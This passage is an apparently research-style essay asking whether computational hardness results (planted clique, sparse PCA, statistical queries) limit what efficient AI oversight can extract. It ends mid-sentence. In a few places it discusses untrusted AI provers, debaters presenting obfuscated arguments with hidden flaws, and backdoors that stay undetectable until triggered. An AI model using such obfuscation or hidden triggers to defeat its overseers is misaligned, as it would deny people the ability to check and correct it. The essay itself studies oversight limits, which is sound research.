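# Do computational hardness results limit how much signal efficient oversight can extract?

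## What does it mean for oversight to miss signal that is there?

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as rewarding intended behaviour correctly even where people cannot judge that behaviour efficiently. Efficiency matters because statisticians and computer scientists have found many problems in which the data fully determine the answer but nobody knows a fast way to find it. If some supervision problems are like that, a supervisor could have all the evidence needed to catch a bad answer but no practical way to use it.

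Suppose a software reviewer grades code that she could not have written. She reads each program, runs it a few times and marks it sound or faulty. Some of her marks are wrong, and probably not at random, since she may go easy on tidy code with confident comments. AI companies train models on judgements like hers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering chat assistants, people rate a model's behaviour and the training reinforces whatever they rated highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this breaks down if a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, because no human rater can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked.

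One remedy is to improve the reviewer's judgement. A second model can criticise the code for her, or a protocol can split the program into pieces small enough for her to check and then combine her verdicts. How much these methods help is unsettled. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether such protocols work on vaguer research tasks, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

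Researchers can also leave the reviewer as she is and count on the trained model to end up better than her marks. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable "weak supervisor" provides the labels used to train a more capable "strong student". Since nobody had a superhuman model to test, they used a small language model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model could copy the mistakes, but it may do better because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) compares this to a person who speaks several languages and takes up Italian, much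 of which is already familiar from Spanish and French.

### What the data determine, and what an algorithm can find

The information-theoretic limit is the best result any procedure could reach from the data with unlimited computing time, so it depends only on what the data contain. An efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Exhaustive search is usually not efficient, because each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations to try.

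Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, but it may still be impractical to run. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that sum-of-squares, a powerful family of polynomial-time methods, would need something like a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory for a problem with 100 variables at a moderate setting.

A toy problem shows that examples can contain enough information to determine a rule before an efficient algorithm can learn it. The rule is a hidden list of plus and minus signs. Each example is a row of random numbers, one per hidden sign, labeled positive or negative according to their sum after each number is multiplied by its hidden sign. After seeing many examples, a learner has to predict the labels of new rows. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional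 Generalized Linear Models*, showed that for very long lists, perfect prediction becomes possible at about 1.249 examples per hidden sign. (At least one per sign is necessary, since each label carries at most one bit.) The best efficient algorithm they knew of, a message-passing method that repeatedly revises its guess for every sign, needs about 1.493. With 1,000 hidden signs and 1,350 examples, then, the examples already determine the rule, roughly speaking, but the algorithm still makes mistakes.

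That window is a statistical-computational gap, a range of conditions in which the data determine the answer but researchers know of no efficient algorithm that finds it, and often believe that none exists. Maleki and colleagues describe three regimes as the usual picture. In the toy problem, error-free prediction is impossible below 1.249 examples per sign, hard between 1.249 and 1.493, and easy above that, where "easy" means only that some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The toy problem is also a planted problem, in which the task is to detect or recover a structure hidden in otherwise random data. The most studied example is planted clique, where the hidden structure is a group of mutually linked nodes in a random network.

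Hardness here means average-case hardness, which is hardness on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. NP-hardness, the textbook notion, concerns the worst case, where an algorithm must succeed on every possible input and a few contrived inputs are enough to defeat it. Average-case hardness is more worrying for oversight because a supervisor can tolerate failing on inputs that never occur.

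It is also much harder to show that no efficient algorithm can find the signal. Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that proving no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such a problem would resolve the P versus NP question, and that researchers cannot at present derive hardness for these problems even by assuming that P and NP differ. They can, however, rule out large families of algorithms. A statistical query algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never single examples, and for many problems theorists can prove that every algorithm of this kind fails. The low-degree method predicts hardness by testing whether polynomials of small degree, such as the degree-three polynomial that counts triangles in a network, can tell data with a planted signal from random data. Both kinds of result provide evidence about efficient algorithms in general, but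 not proof.

### Three errors and two gaps

Suppose a company trains a model on the reviewer's marks, and the model misjudges 18 percent of new programs. The best possible error is the lowest that any procedure could reach from the same evidence with unlimited computing time. The best efficient error is the lowest that any polynomial-time procedure could reach from that evidence. Suppose these are 2 percent and 10 percent. The computational gap is the difference between the best possible error and the best efficient error, from 2 to 10 percent. The method gap is the difference between the best efficient error and the model's error, from 10 to 18 percent, and a better method can close it.

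The trouble is that an experiment normally delivers only the 18. Here are four invented situations that would all produce it:

| Situation | Best possible error | Best efficient error | Error of the method in use | Computational gap | Method gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps matter | 2% | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Poor method | 2% | 3% | 18% | 1 point | 15 points |
| Hard problem | 2% | 17% | 18% | 15 points | 1 point |
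| Poor evidence | 17% | 17% | 18% | 0 points | 1 point |

The company cannot tell from the measured 18 percent which row it is in, but the sensible response differs for each. If the method is poor, the company should look for a better training technique. If the problem is hard, that search is nearly futile, and the company should change the problem by collecting enough data to make it easy or by obtaining evidence in a form that is easier to use. If the evidence is poor, even unlimited computing would not help, and the reviewer has to be better informed.

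The best efficient error is the hardest of the three numbers to determine. An algorithm that reaches 10 percent proves that the best efficient error is at most 10 percent, but the true figure could still be 3. Whenever someone finds a better algorithm, part of what looked like a computational gap turns out to have been a method gap. Barbier and colleagues left open whether some efficient algorithm beats message passing inside the hard window, but said that they knew of none and tended to conjecture that none exists.

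In toy problems, theorists can measure how far a method falls short of the best possible error. Barbier and colleagues ran logistic regression, an off-the-shelf classifier, on the hidden-signs problem with carefully tuned settings, and it did clearly worse than message passing. When they replaced the hidden signs with a mixture of zeros and random numbers drawn from a bell curve, the same classifier came very close to the best possible error. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the method and the problem, and a method's success on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

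A method gap can also remain when the method is optimised well. In simulations in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), gradient descent fitted its training objective about as well as the paper's theory predicts any efficient algorithm can. Its error on new data was still substantially higher than that of a message-passing algorithm built around the true distribution. The limitation was the objective itself, so optimising it further would not have helped. More data can sometimes narrow the gap. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of the attention mechanism used in language models and found that the trained model fell short of the best possible error by an amount that shrank as the number of examples grew.

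In all of these comparisons, the theorist wrote down the distribution that generated the data, so she can calculate the best possible error and give the efficient algorithm the right assumptions. Nobody can write down the distribution of programs that a future AI will produce, or of a reviewer's mistakes about them. For real oversight, the first two columns of the table are therefore unknown. Arguments about them have to rely on simplified models, and people can dispute how closely those models resemble the real case.

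### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong experiments use a yardstick of their own. Besides the supervisor and the student, Burns and colleagues train a third model: the same large model as the student, but with correct labels. They call its performance the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor's accuracy and this ceiling that training on weak labels recovers:

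performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered is 50 percent. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100 percent. The measure is noisy when the supervisor and ceiling have similar accuracy, because it divides by the gap between them. If that gap is only 2 points, a chance change of one point in the student's accuracy moves the score by 50 percentage points.

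The missing 50 percent doesn't measure how much signal the student failed to extract, because the ceiling isn't the information-theoretic optimum for the student's problem. The ceiling is the accuracy that one model reached with one training method on a limited set of correct labels, so a better procedure might well beat it. More importantly, the correct labels are evidence that the student never had. Suppose the supervisor errs in a consistent direction, and nothing available to the student separates the bias from the truth. The best possible accuracy from the weak labels might then be 76 percent, and a student at 75 percent would have extracted nearly everything while scoring only 50 percent. Alternatively, the weak labels and what the large model learned in its earlier training might together be enough for 95 percent accuracy, in which case the same student, with the same score, has missed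 a lot.

A low score can later turn out to have been caused by the method used. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recovered 23 percent of the gap on one dataset of chat preferences with the best of the methods they tuned by hand. A method found by AI agents recovered 97 percent with the same pair of models. Without the second result, a reader could easily have taken the first for a limit of weak supervision.

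### The learner and the overseer

Whether hardness limits oversight can be read in two ways, and a result about one may not apply to the other. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between oversight that produces training signals and a person deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer.

On the learner's reading, the question is whether a student model can extract the truth from weak labels. Its evidence is the labels, the examples they belong to, and whatever it learned in earlier training. The student does the computing, and it is the stronger party, with access to a company's data centre. The labels are bad because the supervisor is limited, not necessarily because anyone is trying to mislead.

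On the overseer's reading, the question is whether an overseer can extract the truth from an AI's outputs, arguments or internal workings, so the weaker party has to do the computing. UK AISI frames this as a trusted verifier with limited computing power interacting with a more powerful but untrusted prover. Treating every polynomial-time computation as feasible for the overseer may be too generous, since the AI can carry out efficient computations that the overseer cannot repeat.

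The AI also chooses much of what the overseer sees, which can make her task far easier or far harder. The reviewer who would never have found a bug can confirm it in seconds if someone gives her an input that crashes the program. Such an input is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets an efficient checker confirm a claim. In debate, a proposed protocol in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, the task can become harder because a debater can present an obfuscated argument, a false argument split into many steps, with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

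An overseer with access to a model's internals can have signal that she is unable to extract. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, determine how it responds to any input, apart from deliberate randomness. An overseer who has the weights therefore has all the information there is about how the model will behave on any input she can name. Yet UK AISI's agenda still lists detecting backdoors as an open problem. A backdoor is a modification that makes a system behave differently on one trigger input, and according to the agenda, it might be impossible to detect that one exists until the system receives the trigger.

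## Where do efficient algorithms fall short of what the data contain?

For several planted problems, theorists can compare what efficient algorithms find with what the data determine, at least up to constant factors, and they often find a wide statistical-computational gap. Nobody can yet say how far backdoor detection falls short of what a model's weights determine.

### Planted clique

Someone builds a network of n points, or vertices, by tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. They then pick k vertices at random and link every pair of them, forming a clique. The task is to find those k vertices in the finished network.

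Random networks contain cliques by chance, so a planted one stands out only if it is bigger than those. A group of k vertices contains about k²/2 pairs, so it forms a clique by chance with probability about 2^(−k²/2). There are fewer than n^k such groups, so the expected number of chance cliques drops below one once k passes about 2 log2 n, which is about 40 for a million vertices. (The formula is an approximation for very large n, and an exact count for a million gives 33.) Above that size, as *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012) notes, the planted clique is almost certainly the only clique of its size, so the network contains enough information to identify it.

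Exhaustive search can find the planted clique. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) describes checking every group of slightly more than 2 log2 n vertices to see whether all its members are linked to each other. A purely random network almost never contains such a group, so finding one reveals the planted clique. But a million vertices contain about 10^192 groups of 40. A faster search extends only those groups that are still cliques. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known time for finding the largest clique of a random network at about n^(½ log2 n), or roughly 10^60 steps for a million vertices. Theorists call this quasi-polynomial time because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas an efficient algorithm's exponent is fixed.

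The simplest fast method is to count each vertex's links. In a network of a million vertices, each has about 500,000 links, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of size k adds about k/2 more. If k is 1,000, the extra 500 links are no more than the ordinary fluctuation, and well over 100,000 outsiders will have as many links as a typical clique member. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review the clique sizes at which different algorithms work. Link counting works from order √(n log n), about 3,700 here, and spectral methods work from order √n, about 1,000. Spectral methods combine weak evidence from all the vertices at once by writing the network as a table of numbers and computing its leading eigenvector, the direction in which the table stretches vectors most.

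"Order √n" leaves room for a constant, which a message-passing algorithm gets down to about 0.61, or a clique of 607 vertices in a network of a million. Kunisky and Mao reached 0.33 in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n tables, and 0.076 in time of at most about n^4.2. If that last figure holds at a million vertices, the algorithm needs a clique of 76, compared with about 40 for exhaustive search. The gap widens in larger networks because the algorithm needs a fixed fraction of √n. In a network of a trillion vertices, it would need a clique of about 76,000, while exhaustive search would need about 80.

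No known polynomial-time algorithm finds a planted clique in an n-vertex random graph when the clique's size is a vanishing fraction of √n. The planted clique conjecture holds that none exists, and researchers still rely on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) bases an encryption scheme on two assumptions, one of which is a version of the conjecture.

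### Sparse principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data points spread out most. Suppose a researcher has d gene readings from each of n patients, and a hidden group of k genes rises and falls together. The direction she wants is sparse, meaning it involves only k of the d readings. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, studied how strong such a pattern must be for a test to detect it. In their model, pure noise has variance 1 in every direction, and the pattern raises the variance along the hidden direction to 1 + θ.

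With unlimited computing time, the smallest detectable θ is about √(k log d / n). Their fast test needs about √(k² log d / n). If θ is held near 1, the number of patients has to be about k log d in principle and about k², times a logarithm, for the fast test. For 100 relevant genes out of a million, k log d is roughly 1,400 and k² is 10,000, up to constants. (Keeping the logarithm in their test would raise the second number to about 140,000.)

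The two formulas differ because noise can mislead the fast test more than an exhaustive search. A researcher with unlimited time tries every group of k genes, about 10^442 of them, and measures how much the patients vary along the best direction within each. Trying more groups makes the strongest false signal larger, but this effect grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about k log d. The fast test replaces the sparse directions with a larger and smoother set of candidates, over which a computer can find the maximum in polynomial time. In that set, noise can contribute as much as k times the largest error in any single entry of the table of correlations between genes. Reducing that contribution below the signal takes about k² log d patients.

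*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* linked improvements to one particular test to the planted clique problem, and Berthet and Rigollet later extended the argument to every polynomial-time test. They used a reduction, which turns instances of one problem into instances of another, so that a fast solution to the second gives a fast solution to the first.

The procedure starts with a network that may or may not contain a planted clique. It picks n random vertices to represent patients and a separate set to represent genes, and keeps only the links between the two sets. It then adds gene vertices until there are d, using a coin toss to decide whether each new one is linked to each patient, and shuffles the labels. Each link becomes a reading of +1 and each missing link a reading of −1. Finally, a coin toss for each patient decides whether to reverse all of that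 patient's signs.

If the network had no clique, the result is pure noise, a table of independent coin tosses. If it had one, some clique members have become patients and others genes. Each of those patients was linked to all of those genes, so within each patient those genes all have the same value, either +1 or, after the reversal, −1. These matching values add variance along a sparse direction, and a bigger clique gives a larger θ.

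Suppose a fast test worked at the information-theoretic limit. When k is about the cube root of n, the recipe turns a clique of about the cube root of the network's size into a signal at that limit. The test would therefore detect cliques of order 100 in a network of a million nodes, where known algorithms need cliques of order 1,000. A test that needs k² patients would not outperform known algorithms in this way, because through the same recipe it only detects cliques of order √n.

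The recipe outputs readings of +1 and −1, so it doesn't establish hardness for the standard model with bell-curve noise, as *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) points out. It does rule out fast tests that have to work across a broad family of noise distributions. For the bell-curve version, Wein lists sparse PCA among the problems where low-degree calculations match the apparent barrier. The gap affects estimation as well as detection. In *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014) showed that if identifying a planted clique is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the hidden direction at the best possible rate.

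### Tensor principal component analysis

A matrix can record how things vary in pairs, and a tensor of order three, which is a cube of numbers, can record how they vary in triples. In Wein's setup for tensor principal component analysis, the entry at position (i, j, l) of an n × n × n cube is λ·xᵢ·xⱼ·xₗ plus independent noise. The squares of the numbers in the hidden list x sum to 1, the noise in each entry follows a bell curve with variance 1, and λ measures the signal's strength.

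With this normalization, recovering x becomes possible in principle when λ is of order n^(1/2), while the best known efficient algorithms need λ of order n^(3/4). For n = 10,000, these thresholds are 100 and 1,000, again up to constants. The same gap has different exponents in papers that scale x or the noise differently.

The lower threshold again depends on how well a wrong candidate can match the noise by chance. Any single candidate for x picks up noise of order 1, and the highest amount among all candidates in n dimensions is of order √n, so the true x stands out once λ is clearly larger than √n. But finding it this way means searching all directions. One fast alternative slices the cube, lays the slices side by side as a table with n rows and n² columns, and applies ordinary linear algebra. This ignores the fact that the columns follow the same hidden x as the rows, so the method needs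 λ to be larger by the extra factor of n^(1/4). Brennan and Bresler derived hardness for tensor PCA from a variant of planted clique in which links join more than two vertices at a time.

### Detecting, recovering and certifying

Wein separates three tasks that have so far been grouped together as "finding the signal". Detection means deciding whether the data contain a hidden structure. Recovery means identifying that structure. Refutation, or certification, means proving that a particular data set does not contain it. A refutation algorithm may output "maybe", but it must never output "no" when the structure is present, and it must output "no" on most samples of pure noise. For the code reviewer, the three tasks would be noticing that somebody has tampered with a program, finding the altered lines, and proving that nobody has tampered with it.

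In planted clique, recovery and refutation are each at least as hard as detection. Finding the clique shows that there is one. A refutation algorithm certifies that a typical random graph has no large clique, and it can never do so when a clique has been planted, so its failure to certify is evidence of a planted clique. All three tasks appear to become feasible once the clique size is of order √n. For detection and recovery, *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* supports this by proving that a fast algorithm for detecting cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for some α > 0, would yield a fast algorithm for finding cliques of size n^(1/2−α′), for some other α′ > 0.

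Proving that a network has no large clique relies on the same table that spectral methods use, with +1 for a link and −1 for a missing link. If the network has a clique of size k, the table's largest eigenvalue is at least k − 1. In a random network of n vertices, that eigenvalue is about 2√n, so a computer can quickly prove that a typical network of a million vertices has no clique much larger than 2,000 vertices. Such a network almost certainly has no clique of 50 vertices either, but nobody knows a fast way to prove that for a given network.

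In other problems, the tasks differ in difficulty. Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, studied a hidden group whose members merely have more links among themselves than expected by chance. Suppose that in a network of a million members, a random pair is linked with probability 50 percent, but a pair inside a hidden group of 10,000 is linked with probability 53 percent. The group adds about 1.5 million links. The total normally fluctuates by about 350,000, so counting all the links reveals that a group exists.

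The count does not show who is in the group. Each member has about 300 extra links, but each vertex's count fluctuates by about 500. Exhaustive search could still identify most of the members, because no group of 10,000 would reach that density by chance. But the example falls on the hard side of Bresler and Jiang's threshold for fast recovery. They also found evidence that refuting dense groups is harder than detecting them. Both results assume a slightly stronger version of the planted clique conjecture, in which the algorithm gets a little information about where the clique is.

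Refutation can also be harder than both detection and recovery. Wein gives the example of a network with a hidden coloring in which no two linked vertices share a color. When the number of colors, c, is large and every vertex has the same number of links, detecting the coloring and partly recovering it become easy once each vertex has more than c² links. Refutation, which here means proving that no such coloring exists, becomes easy only above 4c² links. With 20 colors, these thresholds are 400 and 1,600 links. An oversight method could therefore be good at catching a certain kind of fault and still be unable to certify that a system is free of it.

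### Problems without a gap

Gaps between what the data contain and what efficient algorithms can extract are common. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, a workshop report by Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues, refers to dozens of important estimation problems with a conjectured gap, some so wide that efficient algorithms need orders of magnitude more data. Such lists are not a random sample, though, because theorists look for gaps and write up the ones they find.

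Ordinary principal component analysis, where the hidden direction may involve all the readings, mostly has no gap. In the matrix version of the tensor problem, which uses pairs instead of triples, both thresholds are of order n^(1/2), and computing the leading eigenvector reaches them. The sparse problem becomes the ordinary one as k grows, and the hard region on Wein's map shrinks to nothing. With a million readings from each of about a million patients, if 1,000 genes are involved, signals with θ between roughly 0.03 and 1 are detectable in principle but hard to detect. If 100,000 genes are involved, the hard range runs only from about 0.3 to 1, and it disappears when nearly all the genes are involved.

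Even here, a small gap can remain in the exact trade-off between false alarms and misses. Bresler and colleagues report a result by Wein for a matrix model of this type. Under a strengthened version of the conjecture behind the low-degree method, spectral tests achieve the best trade-off possible in polynomial time, although slower tests can do somewhat better.

Finding two balanced communities is another problem without a gap, at least if the goal is to sort every vertex correctly. Suppose n vertices are split into two equal halves, and each pair is linked with probability α log n / n within a half and β log n / n across halves. Bandeira's *Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* gives the condition for exact recovery as √α − √β > √2. An efficient algorithm succeeds when this condition holds, and no procedure succeeds when √α − √β is below √2. In a network of a million people who each have, on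 average, about 62 links within their own half and 14 to the other (α = 9, β = 2), an efficient algorithm can sort everyone correctly. If the 14 becomes 28 (β = 4), even unlimited computing can't.

The natural way to find the communities is to look for the split that cuts the fewest links, which is NP-hard. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor guide to which statistical problems have a gap.

The two groups of problems seem to differ in how much of the evidence a simple summary can capture. In ordinary PCA and with two balanced communities, every reading or vertex carries a little of the signal, and a fast algorithm can add these up. In the problems with a gap, the structure obeys a further rule, such as "only 100 genes matter" or "every pair in the group has a link". Fast methods can use that rule only in part, unlike exhaustive search. In the gene example, an analyst who ignored sparsity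 would need on the order of a million patients. Fast methods that exploit sparsity need about 10,000 and exhaustive search needs about 1,400, so fast methods achieve most of the possible reduction in sample size.

This is a rule of thumb, and the shape of the structure can matter as much as its kind. In a random network of n vertices with nothing planted, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding any vertex linked to all the earlier ones stops at about log2 n vertices, half the size of the largest clique. Le and colleagues studied networks with two sides, where the aim is to find a set on each side such that every cross pair has a link. If the two sets must be equally large, greedy search again reaches only about half the best size. But if one set must be much larger than log n, it comes close to the optimum in linear time. Brennan and Bresler also list variants of the community problem with many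 groups among the problems with a conjectured gap.

By analogy, a consistent bias across thousands of the reviewer's marks looks more like ordinary PCA, while a fault that appears only when a few lines out of a million are considered together looks more like planted clique. Nobody has proved a theorem that classifies real supervision problems this way.

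## How are such gaps established?

Researchers have proved almost none of these gaps outright. Each claimed gap rests on either an unproved assumption or a proof that covers only a restricted class of algorithms. For planted clique, Kunisky and Mao list four classes of algorithms whose failure supports the conjectured gap, although a method outside all four could still succeed. The classes are statistical query algorithms, low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares, and Metropolis dynamics, a random search that changes its candidate clique a little at a time.

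### Reductions between random problems

Berthet and Rigollet's method for turning networks into gene readings is an average-case reduction. Such reductions apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, including those not yet invented. Brennan and Bresler add that a reduction from planted clique is stronger evidence of hardness than the failure of particular classes of algorithms, because it implies hardness for the classes that fail on planted clique.

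To prove worst-case hardness, a reduction only has to preserve the answer. For example, a textbook reduction starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, and turns it into the problem of finding a large set of vertices with no links between them. It creates a triangle for each clause of the formula, with a vertex for each choice that would satisfy the clause, and links every pair of contradictory choices. The resulting network has a large enough unlinked set exactly when the formula has a solution. But even if the formula is random, the network is built from triangles and doesn't resemble one whose links are chosen by coin tosses. An algorithm that works on typical random networks might fail on it, so the reduction doesn't show that the problem is hard on typical random networks.

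An average-case reduction must turn pure noise into data distributed like the target problem's pure noise, and planted data into data distributed like the target's planted data, without any indication of which it was given. Theorists measure how close it comes by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* gives the guarantee. If the distances for the two cases add up to δ, and a fast test for the target problem has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to ε, then the reduction followed by the test solves the original problem with total error at most ε + δ. For example, if the distances add up to 2 percent and the test's error rates add up to 10 percent, the resulting clique detector has a total error of at most 12 percent, compared with 100 percent for blind guessing.

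The reduction must also keep the signal strong. Deleting links at random, a tempting shortcut that Brennan and Bresler describe, fails to do this. In a network of a million vertices with a planted clique of 1,000, each clique member has a surplus of about 500 links, which is as large as the ordinary fluctuation in a vertex's number of links. Keeping each link with probability 1 in 1,000 cuts the surplus to half a link, but the fluctuation only falls to about 22. The output is a valid example of a dense group hidden in a sparse network, but the reduction has destroyed most of the signal, so it can't show that the problem is hard at the stronger signals where known algorithms begin to fail.

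A reduction can fail less obviously when the target problem involves corrupted data. Suppose the task is to estimate an average with few nonzero entries after somebody has tampered with a fraction of the samples. A reduction could generate clean samples and then corrupt some of them itself. But then it could also output a list of the bad samples, which the solver could use to discard them, and without them this problem has no gap. Brennan and Bresler explain that the difficulty has to come from the hidden clique, not from randomness that the reduction adds.

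A statistical problem is a family of problems, because the number of samples, the number of variables and the strength of the signal can all vary. One early reduction to the bell-curve version of sparse PCA matched the best algorithms only when the signal strength θ was near 1 and the number of patients was near k². It turned the rows of the network's table into patients, which lost half the pattern, because a clique appears in both the rows and the columns but patients are independent of each other. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* matched the best algorithms over a much wider range by turning the network into the table of correlations between genes, which also has a pattern in both its rows and its columns, and then generating the patients from that table.

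This also makes the result less dependent on the exact planted clique conjecture. Suppose someone found a fast algorithm for cliques of size n^0.3, far below √n, but smaller cliques remained hard to find. The full conjectured gap for sparse PCA would still hold as long as the number of relevant genes was below roughly the 0.1 power of the number of patients and there were enough genes in total.

Reductions work best between problems with similar structure. To reach more distant ones, Brennan and Bresler assumed that planted clique stays hard even if the algorithm receives a hint, such as a division of the vertices into k groups that each contain one clique member. For a clique of 100 in a network of a million, that hint removes about 140 of the roughly 1,470 bits of uncertainty about where the clique is. Researchers are still finding reductions to new problems, such as one from planted clique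 to estimating how many holes a shape has, a problem in topology (*Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation*, 2026). Each result applies only to the distribution that the reduction produces, so a reduction to one distribution of programs would not show that other programs are hard to check.

### A gap based on NP-hardness

All of these reductions start from an average-case assumption. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) instead started from a worst-case assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, and they describe their result as the first gap of this sort based on NP-hardness.

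The setting is PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), a standard model of learning from labeled examples. The learner is given a class of possible rules that includes the true one, along with random inputs and their correct labels, and must output a program that predicts the labels of new inputs. For every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, the program's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution must be below a chosen limit with probability at least 2/3. The program may take any efficient form, so the hardness can't come from a restriction on how the learner writes down its answer.

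The theorem says that for any growth function p(n) that is at least n, there is a class of rules on n-bit inputs with three properties:

- A constant number of examples is enough for a learner that may take time exponential in p(n).
- A number of examples proportional to p(n) is enough for a learner that runs in time proportional to p(n).
- Suppose some problem has solutions that a computer can check in time p(n), but no randomized algorithm solves it in time t(n). Then any learner that uses on the order of log t(n) examples needs time of at least some fixed power of t(n)/p(n).

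When p(n) = n, if NP-complete problems have no randomized polynomial-time algorithm, then no polynomial-time learner can learn from on the order of log n examples. The stronger assumption that SAT takes exponential time gives a sharper gap. A learner with δn examples, for some small constant δ, then needs exponential time, but a constant factor more examples lets it finish in linear time.

In this construction, each rule belongs to one SAT formula, and each input consists of a formula and a position number. An error-correcting code expands the solution of the rule's formula into a longer string. If an input contains that formula, its label is the bit at the given position in the string. All other inputs have the label 0. A single example with label 1 therefore reveals the formula, and a learner with unlimited time can solve it and work out every label. A fast learner can wait until it has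 seen most of the encoded bits, then use the code to recover the rest.

A fast learner can't make do with few examples, because it would give a fast way to solve SAT. Suppose it needs only 20. To solve a formula, someone can write down 20 inputs about it and try all 2^20 (about a million) ways of labeling them. From the correct labeling, the learner usually produces a program that predicts the encoded solution, which they can decode and check against the formula. Each extra example doubles the number of labelings to try, so the argument works only when the learner uses very few examples.

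Earlier researchers had shown that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, standard reductions can't use NP-hardness to prove a class unlearnable no matter how many examples the learner has. Blanc and colleagues' proof avoids this obstacle because it only rules out learners that have too little data.

Blanc and colleagues built their class of rules to show a gap, and the learner has to handle every formula, including the hardest, so the result doesn't add support for the conjectured gap in planted clique. They leave open whether the technique extends to long-conjectured gaps or to statistical problems outside PAC learning.

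### Statistical queries

Theorists can avoid unproved assumptions by restricting the algorithm. In the statistical query model, the learner can only submit queries, each consisting of a function that assigns every labeled example a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle (an imaginary source of answers) returns a number within τ of the function's true average, which may be the least helpful number in that range. An average over m real examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to roughly a million examples.

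The classic hard case is parity. Each example is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. There are 2^n possible rules, one for each choice of positions, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. The rules are therefore uncorrelated, so the squares of a single function's correlations with all 2^n rules add up to at most 1. This means that at most 1/τ² rules can shift the function's average by more than τ from what it would be if the labels were coin tosses.

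Each query can distinguish at most 1/τ² rules from a coin toss, where τ is the tolerance. If the true rule is any other one, the oracle can return the coin-toss value, and the learner finds out only that the true rule isn't among those 1/τ². With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million rules out of about 10^30, so the learner needs about 10^24 queries.

Yet parity is easy for an algorithm that sees the individual examples. Each example is a linear equation in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and with slightly more than 100 of them, Gaussian elimination (the school method for simultaneous equations) finds the hidden positions almost instantly. It combines individual examples exactly, which can't be done with approximate averages. However, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that Gaussian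 elimination fails if even a small fraction of the equations are wrong.

Statistical queries matter for oversight because companies train models in a similar way. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its error, averages this over a batch of examples, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Each of these averages is a statistical query. If the batches are large and the program adds enough noise to the gradients, they contain only information that the oracle could have provided. At the precision above, training a model with a trillion parameters for a million steps uses 10^18 queries, far too few to learn an arbitrary parity on 100 bits.

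The likeness weakens as batches get smaller. A gradient computed from one example isn't an average over the data and can reveal the example itself. With precise enough arithmetic, a specially designed network could in principle use its training steps to store the examples and then run Gaussian elimination on them. Ordinary training lies in between, since it uses moderate batches, limited precision and networks that aren't designed to solve equations. The likeness is also imperfect because the oracle's errors can be the worst possible ones, while sampling errors in real data are random.

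The model is also limited to problems with separate samples, as Brennan and Bresler note. The input to planted clique is a single network, which has no separate samples, so results for planted clique use a two-sided version in which each vertex on one side counts as a sample.

### The low-degree method

The low-degree method instead limits the algorithm to evaluating a polynomial of the data. For a network recorded as a table of +1s (links) and −1s (missing links), the polynomial is a sum of products of these values, and its degree is the largest number of values in any product.

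Wein defines the advantage at degree D as the largest ratio that any polynomial f of degree at most D can achieve:

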